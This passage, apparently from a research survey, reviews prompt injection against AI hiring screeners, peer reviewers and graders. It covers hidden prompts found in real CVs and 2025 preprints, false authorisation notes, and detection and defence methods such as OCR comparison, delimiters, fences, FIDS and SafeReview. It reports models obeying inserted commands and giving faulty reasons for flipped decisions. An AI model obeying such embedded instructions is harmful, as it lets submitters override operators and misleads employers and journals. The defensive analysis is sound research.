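PhantomLint divides a document into blocks and compares each with a list of phrases typical of injected prompts. If a passage is similar enough, the tool renders that part of the page as an image and reads it with OCR. It then checks which words appear in the text extracted from the document but not in the OCR output. If the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage, PhantomLint reports a hidden prompt. Checking a small area helps the tool distinguish a hidden prompt from visible examples of prompts on the same page.

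Murray evaluated PhantomLint on 3,402 documents, including the 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It flagged three of those papers, all because of OCR errors, for a false alarm rate of 0.092%. The conference organisers had previously reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the published versions or PhantomLint missed them.

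The evaluation also used 113 real documents known to contain hidden prompts, including 65 CVs and 42 preprints. PhantomLint detected the prompt in all of them and didn't flag six documents with visible prompts. But Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for known phrases, and the tool also relies on a list of such phrases, so the result is weaker evidence that it can detect prompts with unfamiliar wording. Skills or experience hidden in a CV would normally get past PhantomLint because they don't resemble prompts, so the tool suits peer review better than hiring.

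PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. That is workable for a conference, which has weeks to review its papers, but slow for a website that has to respond immediately.

Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, also compared extracted text with OCR, and added rules to identify instructions. Their system correctly sorted ten manipulated papers and ten clean ones. With so few papers, a detector that misses about a quarter of attacks could by chance achieve the same result. The researchers had also inserted the hidden instructions themselves.

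*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduced a much larger test set for forms and business documents, with 29,322 one-page PDFs including invoices, memos and course handouts. The researchers generated the documents with software and added hidden commands to a third of them. Each manipulated file had an unaltered counterpart made from the same original, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a particular layout.

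The best detector in one study combined information about the PDF's structure with the extracted text. In a test on 2,919 files, it caught 971 of the 973 manipulated ones and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean ones. PromptGuard, which used only the extracted text, caught 25% of the manipulated files. Models that used only the structure also did poorly. A simple text-only model scored perfectly, but an audit showed that it relied partly on traces left by the software that created the test files.

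The combined detector's precision was 92.6% because a third of the files were manipulated. If the share were 1%, as at hireEZ, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%, or four false alarms for every correct one. The detector also generalised unevenly to attacks not included in its training. For one type, it scored the manipulated file higher than its unmanipulated counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test the detector against attackers who adapt to it, and they do not claim that it would work on real documents in general.

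### What to do about a mismatch

The text extracted from a legitimate PDF can also differ from the text on the page. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) developed a scanner that checks a file's structure for features that could cause such a difference. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running OCR. They tested it on 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers.

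The scanner reported possible hidden text in 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers, and font problems in 6.81% of the papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of the font warnings by hand and found them all harmless, mostly side effects of LaTeX, the software many scientists use to write papers. A journal that rejected every paper with a font warning would turn away about one in 15, usually because of the software used to write it. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look.

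Hidden-text filters also miss a more basic problem, which is that the extracted text can differ from the visible page even when the file contains no hidden text. Liu and Ming found that an existing PDF tool with built-in safety filters removed some hidden text but did not address these differences.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the evaluator only what OCR or a vision model reads from the page image. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against such mismatches, if the operator applies it to every document. One commercial chat service appeared to read page images for short documents but extracted text for a much longer one, without telling the user. An employer or journal that relies on an outside service would need to test for this.

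Reading the image removes hidden skills as well as hidden commands, without requiring a judgement about the applicant's intent. But OCR makes mistakes, and an operator that discards the extracted text will not learn of attempts to manipulate the evaluator. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that journals keep this information by using software that strips known kinds of hidden text from a manuscript before any model or reviewer sees it, and records what it removed and where. The software would send any text layer that did not match the visible page to a person for inspection. The journal would keep the record for audits but never show it to the reviewers.

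## Keeping submitted text apart from the operator's instructions

An evaluator that reads only the page image doesn't receive hidden text, but it still receives commands written in plain view. Operators that extract text from the file will also fail to detect some hidden commands. Channel separation addresses the commands that reach the model by showing it which words came from the submitter. Some developers train models to treat those words as material to evaluate, not as instructions. An employer that rents a hosted model usually can't retrain it, so it has to mark the submitted text in the prompt.

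### Four ways to mark a résumé

Suppose a résumé contains the line "Three years of SQL". An operator could present it in any of these ways:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Warning | Three years of SQL |
| Delimiters | 7Q4X Three years of SQL 7Q4X |
| Marked text | Three^years^of^SQL |
| Encoded text (base64) | VGhyZWUgeWVhcnMgb2YgU1FM |

To use a warning, the operator leaves the résumé unchanged and instructs the model to treat it as evidence, never as a source of instructions. The other three methods are the versions of spotlighting, and operators normally combine them with a warning that also explains the format.

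The position of the warning may matter. In a study of attacks on automatic grading, *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave to an inserted command. Telling the model before the student's answer that the answer was only data reduced that attention by 54.5%. Two reminders placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. These figures measure attention in one model, so they only hint at the effect on verdicts.

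Delimiters fail if the submitter can reproduce them, because text inside the résumé can then appear to come from outside it. An operator can delete any copies from the submission or generate a new random delimiter for every call. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, note that an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing a delimiter of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*. With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

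In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) compared fresh delimiters with delimiters picked from a fixed pool. With fresh delimiters, the success rate of one disguised attack fell from 88% to 38% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 45% to 38% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the drop on DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The attack used fixed text that did not depend on knowing the delimiter, so the improvement on Llama probably came from how the new delimiters looked, not from their secrecy. Keeping delimiters secret stops a submitter from forging the boundary, but the model can still follow a command inside it.

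Hines and colleagues recommend changing the marker for each call and inserting it at random points in the text, since an attack written without spaces would escape a marker placed only between words. They suspected that the marks help a model tell one source from another, but said they did not clearly understand why the method works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports experiments in which marking instead worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, which made the model less likely to recognise it as a command. If so, the protection may not extend to every kind of text.

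Hines and colleagues got their lowest attack success rates with encoding, but they recommend it only for highly capable models because a weaker one made decoding mistakes. An evaluator that decodes an application incorrectly could miss one of the applicant's qualifications. Base64 also makes the text about a third longer.

### ResumeShield's filters and fence

ResumeShield, which Barach released in September 2026, runs three filters on a résumé before separating it from the operator's instructions. One keeps only what a browser would display. Another deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. The last redacts wording typical of commands. ResumeShield then deletes any copies of its own delimiters from the résumé and encloses the remaining text in the real ones, forming a block Barach calls a fence. The operator's instructions tell the model not to obey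 anything inside the fence.

Barach tested the system on the same 104 synthetic documents as ResumeShield's detector. Half of the 72 inserted commands used well-known wording, and the other half were paraphrases meant to get past the redaction filter. Barach then switched off parts of the defence to see what each contributed. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Parts switched on | Successful attacks (of 72) | Attack success rate |
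|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Redaction of commands | 44 | 61.1% |
| Displayed text only | 24 | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 12 | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0 | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0 | 0% |

The filter that discards text a browser would not display stopped 48 of the 72 attacks by itself. The 12 attacks that got past all three filters were paraphrased commands. The fence stopped all 72 attacks, with or without the filters.

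### Why the fence scored zero

Barach ran this test with a short program as the screener instead of a language model, so that anyone could rerun the test offline and get the same result. The program splits the prompt into the operator's instructions, the fenced block and any text left over, and looks for commands only in the leftover text. If it finds one, it returns a score of 100 and advances the applicant. Otherwise, it scores the fenced block on the applicant's qualifications.

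With the fence on, the whole résumé is inside the block, so the program never checks it for commands, and the success rate would have been zero for any set of attacks. The 100% rate for the undefended pipeline also largely follows from the program's design, because it executes every command it recognises outside the fence, while real models don't follow all of them.

Barach acknowledges this assumption and argues that the ranking should hold anyway, with separation doing better than filtering. But the ranking rests on the same assumption. Suppose a real model obeys a share *q* of unfenced commands and a share *p* of fenced ones. The fence alone leaves an attack success rate of *p*. The filters let through one attack in six in this test, so they leave about *q*/6. The fence is better only if

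*p* < *q*/6.

If a model follows 90% of unfenced commands, fencing would have to reduce that rate to below 15% to outperform the filters. Fencing might achieve this for some models, but a simulation that sets *p* to zero can't show which ones.

The study supports using a fence together with filters. If a model obeyed fenced commands at the same rate however they were worded, the combination would leave about *p*/6, which is better than either alone. The complete defence takes under half a millisecond per document and adds about 55 tokens to the prompt, so an operator can apply it to every résumé instead of only to suspicious ones.

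All 72 attacks were commands, so the results do not cover hidden skills or other false evidence.

### Results from real models

In their November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues tested separation on four open-weight language models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They built 210 résumés for 14 roles. Each role had a baseline résumé and 14 versions that removed or added qualifications.

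The manipulation tests inserted text at the top, middle or end of a résumé. Some insertions demanded a favourable decision, some falsely claimed that the employer had authorised an exception, and others were meant to lower the standard of evidence. The models received each résumé in five ways: as ordinary text, with a warning, and with a warning plus delimiters, marks or base64 encoding. Even when the résumé was presented as ordinary text, the hiring policy was in the system message and the résumé in the user message, so the roles built into chat models did not by themselves prevent manipulation.

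Roy and colleagues report that separation can reduce compliance with these insertions from about 96% to below 6%. This is the best evidence so far that the method works on a hiring evaluator, but the results varied greatly by model. With GPT-OSS, they saw no successful attacks after adding the warning, so delimiters and marks could not reduce the rate further. MiniMax and DeepSeek complied much less often when given the warning and marked text, but Nemotron kept complying under the same format.

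The headline figures therefore can't describe all four models, because only three complied frequently without protection and marking did not make Nemotron safe. An employer that chose Nemotron based on those figures would have a screener that applicants could still manipulate, even though its format looked secure.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found similar variation among models that compare two answers to a question. A note to the evaluator, added to the worse answer, reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of correct verdicts by judges from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families, but 77.3% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which receive the question and each answer in separate fields and return probabilities instead of text. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of these models, but between 16.7% and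 49.0% for the other nine, so separate fields alone did not make a model robust. Subramanian advises measuring a model's resistance before giving it text from users.

Such a test can also miss an attack because of the form of the verdict. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for one software job, the average score MiniMax gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked for a pass or fail, MiniMax shortlisted both versions every time. An attack on the weaker résumé could not have improved a verdict that was already a pass, so a pass/fail test would have shown an attack success rate of zero, while a score would reveal the change. If the evaluator compares résumés side by side, the tester also has to keep their order fixed, because the order alone can change which one the model picks.

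None of these tests used an attacker who adapted to the defence. Dongol (2026) observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a benchmark of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on spotlighting probably overstate the risk to most hiring systems, but they are more relevant to a screening product that applicants can buy or try themselves.

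It is also unknown how often marking or encoding a résumé causes an honest applicant to be wrongly rejected. Hines and colleagues found that marking did not reduce GPT-3.5's performance on four standard language tests, but none of the tests involved judging a person. Roy and colleagues measured judgement and resistance to manipulation in separate experiments, and say the next priority is to test both in the same configuration. Such a test is needed to measure false rejections.

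### Exceptions that staff may authorise

An employer may want to waive a requirement. An evaluator that refuses every request to change the rules would be secure but would also block legitimate exceptions. The system therefore has to identify who wrote each request.

In the audit, the application software put the user's identifier in a part of the prompt that neither staff nor applicants could write to, and the operator's instructions specified which users could authorise exceptions. The same identifier typed into a request or a résumé counted as ordinary text.

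Roy and colleagues tested this arrangement on 56 of the résumés, using requests from staff. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to shortlist someone. Banning all exceptions reduced this to 6%. A list of permissions had the same effect while still letting authorised users make exceptions, and marking the user's text brought the rate down to about 1%. With permissions and marking together, three of the four models complied with every authorised request. GPT-OSS also refused every unauthorised request, including those that falsely claimed authority.

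These controls still work only if the model follows the permissions it reads. Roy and colleagues say that the application must confirm who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential actions. An operator could go further and have ordinary software apply a waiver after the model has assessed the résumé. The model could then treat every request to change the rules as unauthorised, wherever it appeared.

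They also recommend recording a waiver separately from the assessment. An applicant who has a required degree and one for whom the employer waived it may both reach the shortlist. If both records read "requirement met", a reviewer can't tell an authorised exception from a successful manipulation.

### Faults in the stated reasons

When separation fails, the model's explanation may still show that something is wrong. In 2,191 pairs, Roy and colleagues compared the model's ordinary assessment with the one it gave when a staff member or an applicant tried to change the decision. The stated reasons had new faults in all 93 pairs where the attempt succeeded, but in only eight (0.4%) of the 2,098 pairs where the decision stayed the same.

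In some cases the model reported that an applicant met a requirement when the résumé showed otherwise. In others, it described the evidence correctly but made a decision that contradicted the evidence. Even when an attack did not change the model's decision, it could make the model's account of the applicant's qualifications inaccurate.

The test's design helps explain the perfect match between reversed decisions and faulty reasons. The hiring policy required the models to shortlist only applicants who met every mandatory requirement, and the applicant's actual qualifications were the same in both versions. If the original decision was correct, the model could reverse it only by misdescribing the qualifications or by giving reasons that did not support the new decision.

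An evaluator that judges overall suitability may leave no such trace. In Wirth's case study, a reasoning model recommended the unqualified cashier on grounds of cultural fit. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that models judging summaries frequently rationalised their verdicts when the experimenters changed the labels attached to the material. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the decision was sound. In automatic grading, however, Li and colleagues found that the reasons given for a manipulated score often referred openly to the inserted instruction.

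An employer could check the stated reasons against the résumé before acting on a decision. In the audit, using new faults as a detector would have flagged 101 pairs, 93 of them reversed, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 92%. But an employer has no clean version for comparison, so it can't tell new faults from the model's usual mistakes. Those are common, since all four models sometimes overlooked a missing qualification even without an attack. Checking the reasons would therefore also flag many assessments of honest applicants, and a recruiter would have to reread the résumé to tell which kind of error it was.

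## Warning or retraining the evaluator

Marking a résumé shows the evaluator which words came from the applicant. An operator can also teach the evaluator how to respond to manipulation, by adding a warning to its instructions or training it further. In December 2025, Mu and colleagues tested both methods on the same résumés and, unusually, also measured the effect on honest applicants.

### The résumé benchmark

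Mu and colleagues collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements from 14 fields, with about a third of the advertisements in technology. To imitate real applications, they used a language model to measure how closely each profile matched each advertisement, then paired every candidate with up to five of the closest jobs, leaving out weak matches.

The paper describes its test sample as 150 job-candidate pairs, but it compares verdicts on clean résumés for 463 pairs and elsewhere refers to 150 jobs. The sample was therefore probably 150 jobs with about three candidates each. For each pair, the model had to return only a label, from "no match" to "strong match".

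The team inserted four kinds of content: commands, job keywords, invented work experience, and false notes saying that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They put each kind in four places: the start of the candidate's summary, the end of the summary, fields such as the name or location, and the end of the résumé. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning, which made 12 configurations.

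Averaged over all 16 attacks, the success rate was between 21% and 46% for ten configurations. The other two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning set to the minimum, had success rates of 91% and 95%.

These rates partly depend on how often each model gave the top label before any attack, because a candidate who already has that label cannot rise. A small DeepSeek model rated 34.1% of clean résumés a "strong match", so no attack on it could succeed more than about 66% of the time. Some attacks on GPT-5 succeeded over 99% of the time, so it must have given hardly any clean résumés the top label.

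### What extra reasoning added

Mu and colleagues tested three models with more and less reasoning. The table shows the average attack success rate for each, with and without a one-sentence warning about cheating.

| Model | Reasoning | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 35% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 29% | 17% |
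| GPT-5 Mini | Minimal | 95% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Mini | High | 21% | 13% |

Extra reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5 Mini, a modest one to Qwen3 and almost none to GPT-OSS, at least without the warning. Operators therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will be robust.

Mu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models did badly because OpenAI trained them to judge whether their output is safe, and the text of a favourable rating is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 Mini resisted most attacks once it had more time to reason.

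Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are a poor guide to what an employer would see today. The rates also depend on the test. Roy and colleagues later saw no successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B after adding a warning, whereas 17% to 23% succeeded in this study. Newer models are not necessarily safe, however. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a test of 12 models on 898 conference papers, found that hidden instructions were still highly effective and that results varied sharply between model families.

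### Telling the model to reject cheats

The warning in the table is a single rule telling the model to answer "no match" for any candidate who is trying to cheat. It lowered the average success rate in all 12 configurations, by between 4 and 63 percentage points.

Mu and colleagues compared the defences more closely on one model. They do not name it, but its verdicts on clean résumés match those of Qwen3 8B with reasoning off. On this model, the rule reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 32.1%. It had almost no effect on attacks that used false notes about the job requirements. Such a note claims to come from the employer, so the model may not have classified it as cheating by the candidate.

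At Indeed, Akdemir and Levy instead tried warnings meant to make the model ignore the inserted text and assess the rest of the résumé as usual. They reasoned that an applicant might be desperate for work, or might have used a third-party tool that added the text without permission. Under Mu and colleagues' rule, such an applicant should be rejected even if well qualified.

Indeed's evaluator scores a résumé from 0 to 4 on each of the employer's criteria, where 0 means no evidence for the criterion. Akdemir and Levy tested ten insertions on five OpenAI models, with 12 prompt designs and two output formats, in 1,200 experiments. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of zeros.

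Without warnings or marking, attacks succeeded in about half of the experiments. The best design enclosed the résumé in tags and put a warning immediately before and after it. That design stopped all ten insertions on four of the models and eight of the ten on the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano.

Some of the attacks described as stopped may still have had an effect. Each experiment covered 485 criteria, and Akdemir and Levy set a strict threshold for significance because they made so many comparisons. If they corrected for all 1,200 comparisons, an attack that cut the share of zeros from 34% to 23% would still have counted as a failure.

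The best warning also included the claim that the candidate was definitely trying to manipulate the model, whether or not this was true. Akdemir and Levy found no harm from making this claim about every candidate, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they mainly measured the share of zero scores, and left the effect on the overall quality of the scores to future work. An employer would need to know that effect before using this warning on every applicant.

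### Training the model to report inserted instructions

Mu and colleagues' second defence, Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation (FIDS), trains the model itself to point out embedded commands, rather than to ignore them as StruQ and SecAlign do.

Mu and colleagues built the training data, which contain no résumés, from 10,000 examples in UltraChat, a general collection of conversations. Each example has an instruction and some text to apply it to. They picked an unrelated instruction from another example and inserted it between two sentences of the text. One example asks about the market for aircraft parts, and the inserted instruction asks for a list of smartphone features. The inserted instructions are mostly harmless, so the model can't learn to spot them by looking for malice and has to notice that an instruction doesn't belong.

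If *I* is the operator's instruction, *D*′ the text with the foreign instruction inserted, and *θ* the model's adjustable weights, training minimises the average of

−log *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(detect and notify | *I*, *D*′).

The loss is small when the model is likely to identify the foreign instruction and tell the user about it. Mu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the method requires fairly little compute.

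The paper is inconsistent about what the model should do next. In one place it says that the target response also completes the original task, but in another that the model notifies the user without completing it. In its printed example, the model asks the user to clarify. That might suit a chat assistant, but a screener that has to return one of three labels can't ask the employer to clarify.

The table shows how far each defence reduced the attack success rate, in percentage points.

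| Inserted content | Warning | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 11.8 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Keywords | 8.4 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Invented experience | 20.1 | 16.6 | 34.1 |
| False notes about requirements | 0.2 | 26.3 | 39.8 |
| Average | 10.1 | 15.4 | 26.3 |

FIDS was the most effective single defence against the false notes, even though its training data contained no job advertisements. The warning had almost no effect on these notes by itself, but it added 13.5 points when the model had also been trained with FIDS. A plausible explanation is that FIDS helped the model detect the note, and the warning specified which label to give.

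FIDS was least effective against keywords, which contain no instruction for it to report. This is a serious gap, because most of the hidden insertions that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contained no instructions either. The better result for invented experience may not carry over to real cases, because the invented experience in the benchmark came with labels that made it stand out from an ordinary résumé.

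With both defences on, 16.0% of attacks still succeeded on average.

### The cost to honest applicants

Mu and colleagues also ran each defence on unmanipulated résumés and counted how many candidates the model rated a potential or strong match. The last column below is calculated from their acceptance rates.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest candidates accepted | Previously accepted candidates lost |
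|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% | – |
| Warning | 32.1% | 33.7% | 27% |
| FIDS | 26.8% | 35.9% | 22% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% | 42% |

Mu and colleagues report the cost of using both defences as a 19.4-point increase in false rejections among all honest candidates. Among those the model would otherwise have accepted, the loss is

(46.2 − 26.8) / 46.2 = 42%.

If the sample was 463 pairs, about 214 candidates passed with no defence and 124 with both defences. The true loss could be slightly higher than 42%, since the defences may have led the model to accept a few candidates it had previously rejected.

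When few applicants cheat, the defences reject more honest applicants for each attack they prevent. If 1% of an employer's 10,000 applications were manipulated and the benchmark's rates applied, using both defences would prevent about 26 successful attacks and reject about 1,920 honest applicants, or about 73 for every attack prevented. The ratio is about 67 for FIDS alone and 122 for the warning alone.

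Some of the drop in attack success may reflect a harsher model. If a defence makes the model give all résumés lower labels, fewer manipulated résumés will rise above their original label, even if the model has not detected the manipulation. The training data may have contributed to this harshness. Mu and colleagues describe inserting an instruction into every example, so FIDS may never have learned to recognise a document without one.

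Augey and colleagues avoided this problem in RAPIDS by training a separate detector on equal numbers of clean and manipulated résumés. The evaluator does not change, so its assessments of unflagged applicants stay the same. Training took under an hour and cost a dollar or two, so for an employer worried about injected commands, RAPIDS looks like better value than FIDS.

Mu and colleagues recommend that employers using FIDS relax their acceptance threshold to make up for the harsher verdicts. This would restore the number of candidates who pass, but they would not necessarily be the same candidates who would have passed without FIDS.

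It is also hard to say how many of the lost candidates deserved to pass, because the benchmark's three human annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12 with three labels and 0.17 with two, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The weak agreement also limits the benchmark's evidence on unsuitable candidates. The 42.2% promotion rate for clearly unsuitable candidates is based on the 19 pairs that all three annotators rejected, so a few unusual résumés could have shifted it considerably.

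### SafeReview: training against a changing attacker

FIDS trains on a fixed set of insertions, and an attacker may find wording unlike any of them. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, April 2026), a study of automated peer review, instead trained the evaluator against a second model that kept changing its attacks.

The evaluator was DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that simulates four reviewers and averages their ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Training ran for three rounds on 500 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, half of them accepted. In each round, the attacking model adapted to the current evaluator, which then trained on a new set of manipulated papers.

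The reviewer learns from pairs of its own reviews. Let *s* be a paper and *s*′ the same paper with text inserted. The model reviews both, producing *y*⁺ for the clean paper and *y*⁻ for the manipulated one. Training then shows it only the manipulated paper and teaches it to prefer *y*⁺. For any review *y*, define

*r*(*y*) = *β* log [*π*(*y* | *s*′) / *π*₀(*y* | *s*′)]

where *π* is the probability that the model in training would write that review, *π*₀ is the same probability for the model from the previous round, and *β* is a constant. A positive *r* means that training has made the review more likely. The loss for each paper is

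−log *σ*(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻))

where *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the manipulated paper's review to the clean paper's. This general method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The objective is therefore for the model to give a manipulated paper the review it would have given without the insertion. The model doesn't have to reject or report the authors. In one example, the original reviewer gave a paper 4.0 when it was clean and 6.5 when it was manipulated, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. SafeReview gave the manipulated version 4.75 and rejected it.

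Xin and colleagues acknowledge that this objective rewards consistency, not better reviewing. If the original model undervalues a good paper, *y*⁺ is an unfair review, and training teaches the model to repeat it.

### How well SafeReview worked

The test used papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2024, and attacks from three models. This table shows how often the AI reviewer accepted a paper that the conference had rejected. "One round" is a version that trained against a single, unchanging attacker.

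| Attacking model | No defence | One round | SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean papers) | 30.1% | – | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

SafeReview removed roughly half of the increase each attack caused. In the two Qwen tests, most of that benefit came from training against any attacker at all, and further rounds added only one or two points. A two-point difference on the 1,286 test papers is about 17 wrongly accepted papers, and Xin and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates.

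The SafeReview paper's preferred measure is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and those of human reviewers. Under the Qwen3 4B attack, the correlation was 0.409 with SafeReview, 0.343 with one round of training and 0.354 with no defence. Without any attack, the undefended model scored 0.365. The attack therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.011, so most of SafeReview's 0.055 improvement over the undefended model can't come from undoing the attack's damage.

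Two features of the study may help explain the improvement. Xin and colleagues used the conference's actual decisions to help construct the training pairs, so the model may have learned something about which papers are good. They also chose how long to train by comparing results at several stages, and 0.409 was the highest result. With slightly more training, the result fell to 0.390.

Unlike FIDS, SafeReview did not make the evaluator harsher towards honest submissions. The model wrongly rejected 36.7% of the clean papers that the conference had accepted, down from 45.9%. This is encouraging, but even a perfect defence of this kind would only preserve the judgement of a model that still often disagrees with the conference.

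About a fifth of decisions still changed when the attacker inserted text, and the rate was 30.4% for papers just below the acceptance line. Some of these changes were probably due to chance. SafeReview's ratings for the same paper varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, whereas the attack raised the average rating in any quality group by at most 0.24 points.

Xin and colleagues also found that the four simulated reviewers, who normally disagree, nearly always gave the same rating under attack, though their written reviews remained varied. The typical spread in ratings fell from 0.88 points to 0.09, and SafeReview restored it to 0.78. A journal could treat unusual agreement as a possible warning sign, but nobody has tested this as a detector, and the measurement covers only 140 papers on which the defence worked.

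### Comparisons and limits

Xin and colleagues report that SafeReview beat three existing defences: a warning in the system prompt, SecAlign and the detector PromptGuard 2. Part of the comparison is hard to interpret. They say they used their strongest attacker, but SafeReview's figures match those for a weaker attacker, Qwen3 4B. SecAlign's figures match those for one round of their own training.

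They also criticise PromptGuard 2 for rejecting 88.1% of the papers that deserved acceptance. But every paper in this test contained an insertion, so a perfect detector that rejected every paper it flagged would have rejected all of them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often PromptGuard 2 flags papers without insertions. Because a good paper can contain a hidden instruction, a journal has to decide whether to reject such a paper or review it on its merits.

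Training also ends with the reviewer's turn, so the attacker in the training loop never adapted to the final reviewer. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by letting the attacker adapt to each finished defence. Xin and colleagues tested only instruction-like insertions in computer science papers and do not claim that SafeReview resists subtler manipulation.

A journal that rents a hosted model can't retrain it this way. In tests, attacks developed against the open reviewer also worked on three hosted models, raising the share of wrongly accepted papers from 24.5% to 86.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19.9% to 84.1% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and from 32.7% to 51.6% for GPT-5.4.

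An operator in this position could use language models to improve the warning instead of retraining the evaluator. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) did this for an automated grader in *AEGIS*. One language model repeatedly revised the attacks, and another revised the instructions for detecting them. After eight rounds, the instructions caught 84% of 143 manipulated essays from a real university course, compared with 64% for a warning written by a person. They also flagged 11% of honest essays, compared with 9% for the human-written warning. The revised instructions told the model to report manipulation when in doubt, which may account for some of these false alarms.

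Liu and colleagues developed the instructions on GPT-4.1-mini and tried them unchanged on other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the manipulated essays, but GPT-4.1-nano caught only 15%. An operator that switches to a cheaper model would therefore have to test the instructions again, and probably rewrite them.

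## Peer review

SafeReview protects an AI reviewer that a journal would run itself, but most authors who have hidden prompts in papers were probably targeting a chatbot that a human reviewer consults in private. The reviewer operates that chatbot, so the conference or journal can't choose the model, write its instructions or add a defence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools when reviewing, often against the rules.

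### The 2025 preprints

In July 2025, reporters in Tokyo found hidden prompts in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) traced the papers to 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journalists found 17 such papers, all on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes a separate search on 7 July that found 18, with none on four other preprint servers.

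Both counts are minimums. Murray's test set for PhantomLint, later that year, contained more than twice as many. Philosophy News explains that the prompts came to light because arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files, lets anyone download them and keeps every earlier version. Conference submissions are usually less open, so an author who deleted the prompt before posting a preprint would have escaped notice.

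The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. According to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, one decided that the text was inappropriate and withdrew the paper. Another called it a defence against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI at all.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defence because all 18 prompts were requests for praise or acceptance. Someone who only wanted to catch reviewers using AI could have hidden an instruction that gave the author no advantage, such as a request to review a different paper. However, many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another without much thought, and one author told Philosophy News that the idea came from a post on X. The article therefore classes the prompts as a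 "questionable research practice", which is less serious than misconduct.

*AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that several authors withdrew their papers from preprint servers and conference proceedings, and that some apologised. The author who spoke to Philosophy News also said that a major conference had just rejected one of their submissions for containing a hidden prompt. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that at least one conference had started checking submissions for hidden prompts.

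### Whether the prompts work

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five of the prompts found in preprints. They added each prompt to two papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect on the scores.

They then wrote two prompts of their own to raise scores, adapted them to the format each model expects, and tried them on three models. The table shows average ratings out of 10.

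| Model | Papers | Clean | With first prompt | With second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

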